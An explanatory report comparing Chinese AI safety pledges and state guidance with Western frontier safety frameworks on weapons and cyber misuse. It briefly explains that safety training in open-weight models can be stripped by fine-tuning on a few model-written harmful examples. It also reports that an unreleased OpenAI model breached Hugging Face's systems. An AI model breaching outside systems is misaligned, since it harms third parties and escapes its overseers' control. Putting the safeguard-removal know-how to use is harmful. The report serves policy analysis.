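# Chinese AI Developers' Safety Commitments and Frontier Risk Frameworks on Chemical, Biological, Nuclear and Cyber Misuse

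## What is being compared, and how can closeness be judged?

Since 2024, Chinese companies that build large AI models have signed several voluntary safety pledges, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has published a long framework for managing the most severe risks. Western companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks since 2023, and Chinese government bodies have issued guidance on AI risk. All of these texts cover catastrophic misuse, though at very different lengths. Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause mass harm, in this report through weapons or cyberattacks.

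### Misuse, and what a model adds to it

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophic event as an exceptionally destructive one that persistently affects many people over a wide area, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It notes that China's natural-disaster plan and California's frontier AI law set similar thresholds. According to the paper, AI could cause such an event either by giving malicious people the knowledge they need to build a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping its creators' control. Only the first of these is misuse. Many documents cover both, but a paper can discuss loss of control at length without mentioning nerve agents.

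Specialists group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN, and usually list cyberattack alongside them. Making a pathogen or nerve agent takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and a model can supply only part of that. But an attack on a computer network is mostly code, so a capable model can carry out much of it by itself. Defenders want the same capability. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that defenders can run freely downloadable models on their own machines to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.

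Whether a model is dangerous depends on the knowledge it contains, the requests it refuses, and how much it helps an attacker. People often confuse these three things. WMDP-Bio, a commonly used set of multiple-choice questions, tests a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. A high score suggests that the model contains information an attacker could use, but it does not show that the model will provide it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Counting how often a model refuses such requests measures the effect of that training, not the model's underlying knowledge.

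Neither number shows whether a model would help an attacker get further. That requires comparing what a person can do with the model against what the same person could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and other existing resources. Researchers call the difference uplift. A model that answers every question provides no uplift if the answers are in any undergraduate textbook. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole releases, arguing that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

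Refusal is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence about Chinese models because several leading developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can then train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues report that this takes only a small number of harmful examples, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model are not much more robust. Researchers broke some of the best by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it after modification. They rate filtering the training data among the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned, though an attacker can still supply the missing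 information through a search tool.

However, the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced actors. I would not give this argument much weight, and neither do they, because one competent team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else.

### The bodies involved

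Most Chinese company pledges on AI are connected to a government ministry. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) brings together companies and academic institutions. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the head of CAICT is also the alliance's secretary-general. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, concludes that this role probably gives CAICT a high degree of influence over the industry. CAICT has also run third-party AI evaluations since 2018.

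The Cyberspace Administration of China is the body that can stop a product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), developers of public chatbots must give cyberspace regulators access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the Administration and issues much of the state's AI safety guidance. Its best-known guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding.

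The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in October 2025.

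Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs to that network. It is a state-backed research institution, not a commercial developer, and it both does AI research and tests models built by others. It wrote the Shanghai framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Concordia AI also wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight models with Zhipu (the Beijing developer of the GLM models, known abroad as Z.ai), and it publishes a detailed English-language newsletter on AI safety in China. The newsletter is a useful record of events, but Concordia AI has an interest in how the frameworks it co-wrote are judged.

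### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and English translators have not always chosen the same one. Concordia AI noticed that when the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI in July 2024, the official English version used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". The AIIA's December 2024 pledge is called the "Safety Commitments" in English, and its revision seven months later is called the "Security and Safety Commitments Framework", though both Chinese titles use *anquan*.

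A company's promise of *anquan* testing does not by itself show that it will test for weapons risks. The word also covers leaked customer data, poisoned training data, hacked servers and forbidden political content, and the company may have those in mind instead.

### Three documents that are easy to confuse

Two of the main Chinese documents appeared in the same month and have "Framework" in their titles, but one is a company pledge and the other is a technical document by researchers.

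| Date | Document | Who is behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | Companies from several countries, at the AI Seoul Summit | International voluntary pledge; Zhipu signs |
| December 2024 | AIIA Commitments | AIIA and 17 Chinese companies | Domestic voluntary pledge |
| July 2025 | Shanghai Framework, version 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Risk management framework offered to developers |
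| 26 July 2025 | 2025 Commitments Framework | CnAISDA members, led by CAICT | Revision of the AIIA Commitments |
| July 2026 | Shanghai Framework, version 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Revision of the Shanghai Framework |

The only document in the table from outside China is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined it in February 2025. Within China, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) came first, followed by CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT presented the framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as building on the earlier text.

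*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and its update of the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have nearly the same name as the Shanghai Framework, but they contain the results of testing models against the framework, not the framework itself. The version numbers are also easy to confuse, because TC260 numbers its own framework separately. It released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, as Jiang (2025) reported for China Daily in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, and version 3.0 in September 2026.

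### Who is closer, and closer to whom?

The claim that Chinese developers follow Western practice more closely than state guidance is ambiguous. It could mean that the developers are closer to Western practice than the Chinese state is, or that they are closer to Western practice than to the state's guidance.

"Who is closer" is the question of whether the developers are closer to Western practice than state guidance is. "Closer to whom" is the question of whether the developers are closer to Western practice than to state guidance. The two can have different answers. Suppose, using invented scores for strictness, that Western practice gets 5, state guidance 1 and the developers 2. The developers are 3 points from Western practice and state guidance is 4 points from it, so the developers are closer. But the developers are only 1 point from state guidance, so they are much nearer to it than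 to Western practice. When the developers fall between the two, as here, any score above the state's makes the answer to the first question yes, but the answer to the second is yes only if they are more than halfway to the Western score.

State guidance may cover a danger that a company pledge omits, while the pledge includes a kind of testing that the guidance does not call for. A single total score would hide these differences, so it is better to compare the documents feature by feature.

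D also covers three separate things: company pledges, the Shanghai laboratory's research, and what companies actually do. The laboratory is hard to classify because the state backs it, and whether it counts as a developer or as part of the state determines whose score its framework improves. The pledges are not purely the companies' own either, because CAICT had a part in them.

The term "Western" also needs some care. Western practice centres on the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk is too high and what it does if that level is reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve developers with such a document. None is Chinese, but the label "Western" is loose because the twelve include Naver, which is South Korean,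 and G42, which is from Abu Dhabi. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all the published frameworks set triggers for both weapons and cyberattack, so these risks are a reasonable place to look for convergence.

### Five tests

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the AIIA Commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul Commitments. This is plausible at the level of headings, since in both, companies promise to manage risks and test their models. But that general similarity doesn't show whether the two are also similar on weapons and cyberattack. The five tests below make that narrower comparison. They were devised for this reference, and no government or standards body has adopted them.

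1. Does the document name the hazard? It has to mention CBRN weapons, or cyberattacks that people carry out with the model's help. The 2025 Commitments Framework has a line about abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which Zhang and colleagues read as "a possible nod to preventing catastrophic misuse". A possible nod is not a name.
2. Does it set a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a defined response? A promise to "manage biological risks" sets none. A statement that the developer will act once a model can guide an untrained person through making a known agent does.
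3. Does it require testing against that threshold? This calls for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do the harmful thing. Counting refusals will not do, for the reasons above.
4. Does it attach a consequence? Something has to follow when a model crosses the line. Western frameworks differ a good deal here: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for pausing development.
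5. Does it provide for publication or outside checking? Either will do, so long as it covers the weapons and cyber tests and not just safety in general.

An earlier yardstick, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), covers company frameworks from risk identification through to governance. The five tests used here are cruder, so they can also be applied to a short pledge or a state standard.

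The criteria for judging closeness favour the West. They include a named hazard, a threshold, a test and a consequence, which are roughly the parts of a frontier safety framework, so documents of that type start with an advantage and a licensing system can look weaker than it is. The Cyberspace Administration can already block a launch by withholding approval, and its officials' access to the model provides an outside check. Under these criteria, that power counts only where officials use it to test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, not where they block a chatbot over its political answers.

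The tests assess what companies publish rather than what they do. A company can therefore score well with a document its engineers never read, or score badly despite doing some of the safety work. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly evaluated its models for cyber-offence capabilities without publishing the results, as Zhang and colleagues mention.

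## How do Western developers handle weapons and cyber misuse?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Most such frameworks are based on a promise that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. Anthropic described its original policy in these "if-then" terms when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

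### From threat model to release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with threat models, which describe how somebody with an AI model could cause severe harm. For misuse, they cover CBRN attacks, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Google DeepMind then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need for the harm to happen, and uses that set as the threshold, or "Critical Capability Level".

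Staff test a new frontier model against the thresholds before its first release outside the company. They try to give it the tools and extra computing time that an attacker might add, because a model tested without them could score misleadingly low. Models also improve between full assessments, so Google DeepMind sets an earlier alert threshold as a buffer. When a model reaches that threshold, the company examines it more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan may include moving the alert threshold if the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

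A model at a critical level needs security measures to keep thieves from copying its parameters, or weights. It also needs deployment measures, such as refusal training and user monitoring, to make it harder to misuse through the normal product. Staff also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind can release a model that has crossed a critical threshold without breaching its framework. When deciding whether to release, it weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and how often such harms have happened before. It also considers other companies' models. If an equally capable one is already public with few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own model probably adds little risk. It can also satisfy the security requirement by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights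 outweigh the risks.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, write that no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way. The provision for external review is weaker. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if a report has heavy redactions and covers a "highly capable" model. The policy defines "highly capable" by the ability to automate AI research, so being able to help somebody build a bioweapon does not by itself qualify a model.

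Many frameworks lack some of these parts. METR compared twelve in December 2025 and found deployment safeguards in all of them, but thresholds in only nine. Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds in the table below come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's weapons thresholds come from METR's quotations, its High cyber level from a Particle News summary, and its Critical cyber level from *Path to Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. Google DeepMind's CBRN wording is from version 3.0 of its framework,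 also as METR quotes it. Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN in April 2026.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. **CB-2:** replaces scarce specialist expertise, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel one. | No threshold |
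| OpenAI | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating a known chemical or biological threat. **Critical:** lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological one with no human intervention. | **High:** could enable working exploits for unknown flaws, or assist stealthy intrusions into company networks. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. |
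| Google DeepMind | **Critical level:** gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in CBRN scenarios to add expected harm on a severe scale. **Tracked level:** significant risks below that. | **Critical level** for help with developing, preparing or carrying out an attack. No tracked level. |

All three developers measure weapons uplift against a world without today's AI. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline that excludes generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model on the market would make the next one look harmless. But Google DeepMind reintroduces a moving baseline when it decides whether to release a model, because it then compares the model with whatever its rivals have already released.

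The most obvious gap is Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold. Its policy had listed cyber operations as under assessment but never set a formal threshold for them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed all mention of cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy contains no explanation for these removals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to end in catastrophe.

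Anthropic covers cyber offence and all four kinds of CBRN threat in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also has risk tiers for cyber offence and CBRN, whereas its better-known Preparedness Framework leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

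### The thresholds in use

OpenAI's models have quickly become more capable at cyber tasks. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level.

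On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers who do authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 flaws as high severity and has begun releasing fixes.

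The framework passages that METR quotes require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk at the Critical level, during development as well as before release, and OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. This is more permissive than Axios's December 2025 description of Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release, which might make it look as if OpenAI broke its own rule.

Accounts differ on who does this work inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

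The same post describes OpenAI's restraint in pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These are real sacrifices, but the post is mostly about containing models and making them behave as intended. The post followed an incident in July in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that breach and the Astra finding as the reasons for stronger safeguards. Dangerous cyber skills also matter for misuse, but this isn't a clear example of a company holding back a model because its customers might abuse it.

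On weapons, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. Reaching CB-1 commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate systems that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would not have to stop, but it would extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

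Anthropic also rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. The earlier threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one covers models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and its version history (Anthropic, 2026) gives the aim as better tracking "the threat model of concern". But the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team months of work without replacing a specialist the team could not hire.

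### The retreat from promises to pause

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

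Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Both promises define "highly capable" in terms of automating AI research, so crossing CB-1 or CB-2 is not enough to trigger either one. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

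Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another argument that is more awkward for the company. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

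The rewrite angered some people who had believed the old promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds partly because the old promise had always been weaker than it sounded. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they also say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, so the footnote does not answer thezvi's complaint.

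OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

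Clauses about rivals make sense for an individual company, since pausing does little good if customers can get the same capability from a competitor. They are more worrying when several companies adopt them, because one company's release gives the next a reason to relax its own standards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

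### Scoring the frameworks against other industries

Stelling and colleagues wrote their study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their model, a company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign that the risk is rising and another that its controls work. If the risk measure passes its limit, the controls must meet a matching standard, and if they can't, the company pauses.

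Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the top score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard for a young industry doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median company and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

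No company scored 25% or higher for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most use phrases like "may consider" for serious decisions such as pausing development. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment.

The scores rate what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to an earlier version that still contained the promise to pause.

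### The five tests on the best and worst cases

Anthropic leads SaferAI's ranking, but OpenAI has the strongest single document on the narrower question of weapons and cyberattack. Its Preparedness Framework names cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological or nuclear weapons, and sets two thresholds for each hazard it names, High and Critical. It requires tests that try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at Critical it must have such safeguards during development too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises clearer guidance on what OpenAI discloses, and the company did announce the Astra finding. OpenAI therefore passes all five tests, though it judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

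Anthropic's policy would also pass for chemical and biological weapons, but it fails the first test on cyberattack, a hazard that appears instead in the compliance framework.

Cohere does worst among the companies with a framework. It names malware, which partly meets the first test, but METR's comparison lists no CBRN risk, capability threshold or condition for withholding a release for Cohere. Without a threshold, Cohere cannot pass the tests that require an evaluation against one and a consequence for crossing it. METR credits it with accountability measures, but these count toward the fifth test only where they cover weapons or cyber evaluations.

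The French developer Mistral fails all five because it has no document to assess. It promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul Commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it in December 2025 among six signatories that had not done so, and it still had no framework by June 2026. Mistral told Axios that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. A bank might well add them, but someone who downloads a model to write malware will not.

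## What does Chinese state guidance say about weapons and cyber misuse?

Western frameworks are promises that developers make about their own models. The nearest equivalent from the Chinese state is advice to the whole industry from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Since 2024, TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly discusses weapons and cyberattacks. It also oversees a largely unrelated technical standard for chatbots and similar services, which supports the approval process that public services go through before launch.

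### Weapons and cyberattack in the first framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are flaws in the technology, such as bias, and half come from how people use it. Clause 3.2.1(d) covers the use of AI in cyberattacks to find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code, send phishing emails, scan networks and manipulate people. Clause 3.2.2(b) covers ordinary crime and terrorism, including the use of AI to teach criminal techniques.

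Clause 3.2.2(c), on technologies with both civilian and military uses, contains the strongest language. TC260 warns of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles. It also describes AI designing "cyber weapons that launch network attacks on a wide range of potential targets". The clause omits radiological weapons, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets no threshold for them.

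TC260's passage about non-experts describes what Western safety researchers call uplift, much as OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 do. But OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that crosses its threshold. TC260's passage is an entry in a list of risks, and it does not require developers to check whether their models fit the description or to act if they do.

TC260 matches its risks to countermeasures in a summary table at the end of the framework. These are the ones that bear on weapons or cyberattack:

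| Clause | Measure | Risks TC260 matches it to |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2(c) | Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training | Improper or poisoned training data; data leaks |
| 4.2.1(a) | Protect the running model from interference and tampering | Abuse for cyberattacks, among others |
| 4.2.2(a) | Limit the service to its intended use and cut features that people might abuse | Crime; misuse of dual-use technology |
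| 4.2.2(b) | Get better at tracing end use, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction | Crime; misuse of dual-use technology; economic and social risks |
| 5.1 | Register systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity | All risks from use |

Keeping weapons data out of training is the most demanding of these measures. It is also probably the most useful for open-weight models, because Tse and colleagues rate data filtering among the most durable defences. But TC260 does not define "sensitive". A developer could take it to cover a few weapons manuals or a large part of microbiology, and removing that much microbiology would make the model worse at medicine.

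A developer can trace end use by checking the logs of a chatbot it runs, but it has no logs from copies of the model that other people have downloaded. Removing risky features is also less reliable for downloaded models, because whoever has a copy can train those features back in.

In the cyberattack row, the measure doesn't seem to match the risk. Clause 3.2.1(d) covers using AI to attack other people's networks, but the measure paired with it protects the AI itself from attack, and a completely tamper-proof model could still write malware for its owner. TC260 handles the cyber weapons in clause 3.2.2(c) somewhat better, matching that clause to the limits on features and the tracing of end use.

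TC260 also doesn't make clear who has to do what. It addresses the technical measures to developers, service providers and users together, then gives each group its own guidelines. None of the ten guidelines for developers mentions weapons or cyberattack. Developers should "regularly conduct safety and security evaluation tests" and write detailed reports on them, but they can choose which dangers to test for. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities and reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a product. These precautions are sensible, but they only help once somebody has noticed the misuse.

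### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre. The Cyberspace Administration guided the project, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts weapons misuse as part of a "significant evolution in risks covered". This slightly overstates the change, because the first version already named the same weapons. Version 2.0 adds an explanation of how the danger arises.

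Version 2.0 describes the risk as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The phrase refers to dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, not to an AI system escaping its creators' control. According to China Daily (2025), TC260 explains that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge of these fields. TC260 adds that extremists and terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

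The guidance has changed its description of the risks more than its proposed countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer quote a countermeasure that calls for excluding sensitive weapons data from training, in almost the same words as the 2024 version. It does not address retrieval, which can give a model access to the information that the developer filtered out.

Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. TC260 warns that such models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, it proposes stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from a base model to products built on it. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, since inherited flaws are a different problem from criminals deliberately retraining a model that works as intended.

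The closest thing to a threshold is a new grading scheme. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, describes the scheme's five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, but not on its ability to help with a weapon. Intelligence may be a rough substitute, since more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but a small model trained on virology papers could be a serious danger despite doing badly at most other things.

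Neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC report any change to the clauses on cyberattack.

### Is the framework advice or diplomacy?

The framework is not binding, so its influence depends on whether Chinese officials and developers act on it. TC260 may have written it largely for foreigners, since both versions came with an official English translation and the first version's stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

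Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. The Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had also drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

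Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this sort of guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. That seems plausible for content labels, where it has already happened. It is less certain for weapons, because Sheehan and Singer also say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

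### After version 2.0

TC260's next documents did little to turn the warnings about weapons into requirements. A week after version 2.0, it released guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report focuses on operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

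On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology. By 23 September, TC260 had released version 3.0 of the framework, which may therefore meet criteria that version 2.0 does not.

Concordia AI describes a new AI provision in China's Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal that creates no binding obligations for developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. China also has no general AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared. One scholarly proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require licences for high-risk AI activities, which could in principle let officials require tests for weapons-related risks.

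At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements showing China's willingness to cooperate, so its sample is not balanced. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety, including misuse, has risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the government hasn't made up its mind about it.

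### CnAISDA and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

CnAISDA and its 2025 Commitments Framework are often cited as evidence of the Chinese position, but both are weaker than TC260's framework. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's main job as representing China abroad, so it has no obvious way to make a developer test a model, whatever its founding statement contains about terrorists or early-warning thresholds. The Commitments Framework does address developers, but it is a voluntary pledge.

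In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about CBRN misuse. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference treats the session as one of the main events.

The conference also produced the other source, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI credits the plan with detailed safety proposals but considers its implementation unclear. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, another Chinese forum, later proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. These are proposals for cooperation between countries, and a developer could support all of them without testing its own models for weapons risks.

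### The standard that services have to meet

The generative AI standard is much more concrete. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 proposed and administers it, and AI companies helped draft it. It applies to anyone who provides AI-generated content to the public, but mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include an ordinary chatbot.

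The standard is meant to support "filing and registration management", among other things. Filing is the approval that a public service needs from cyberspace regulators before launch. The standard gives developers tests to run, which officials and outside evaluators can also use as a reference.

The procedure revolves around a bank of test questions:

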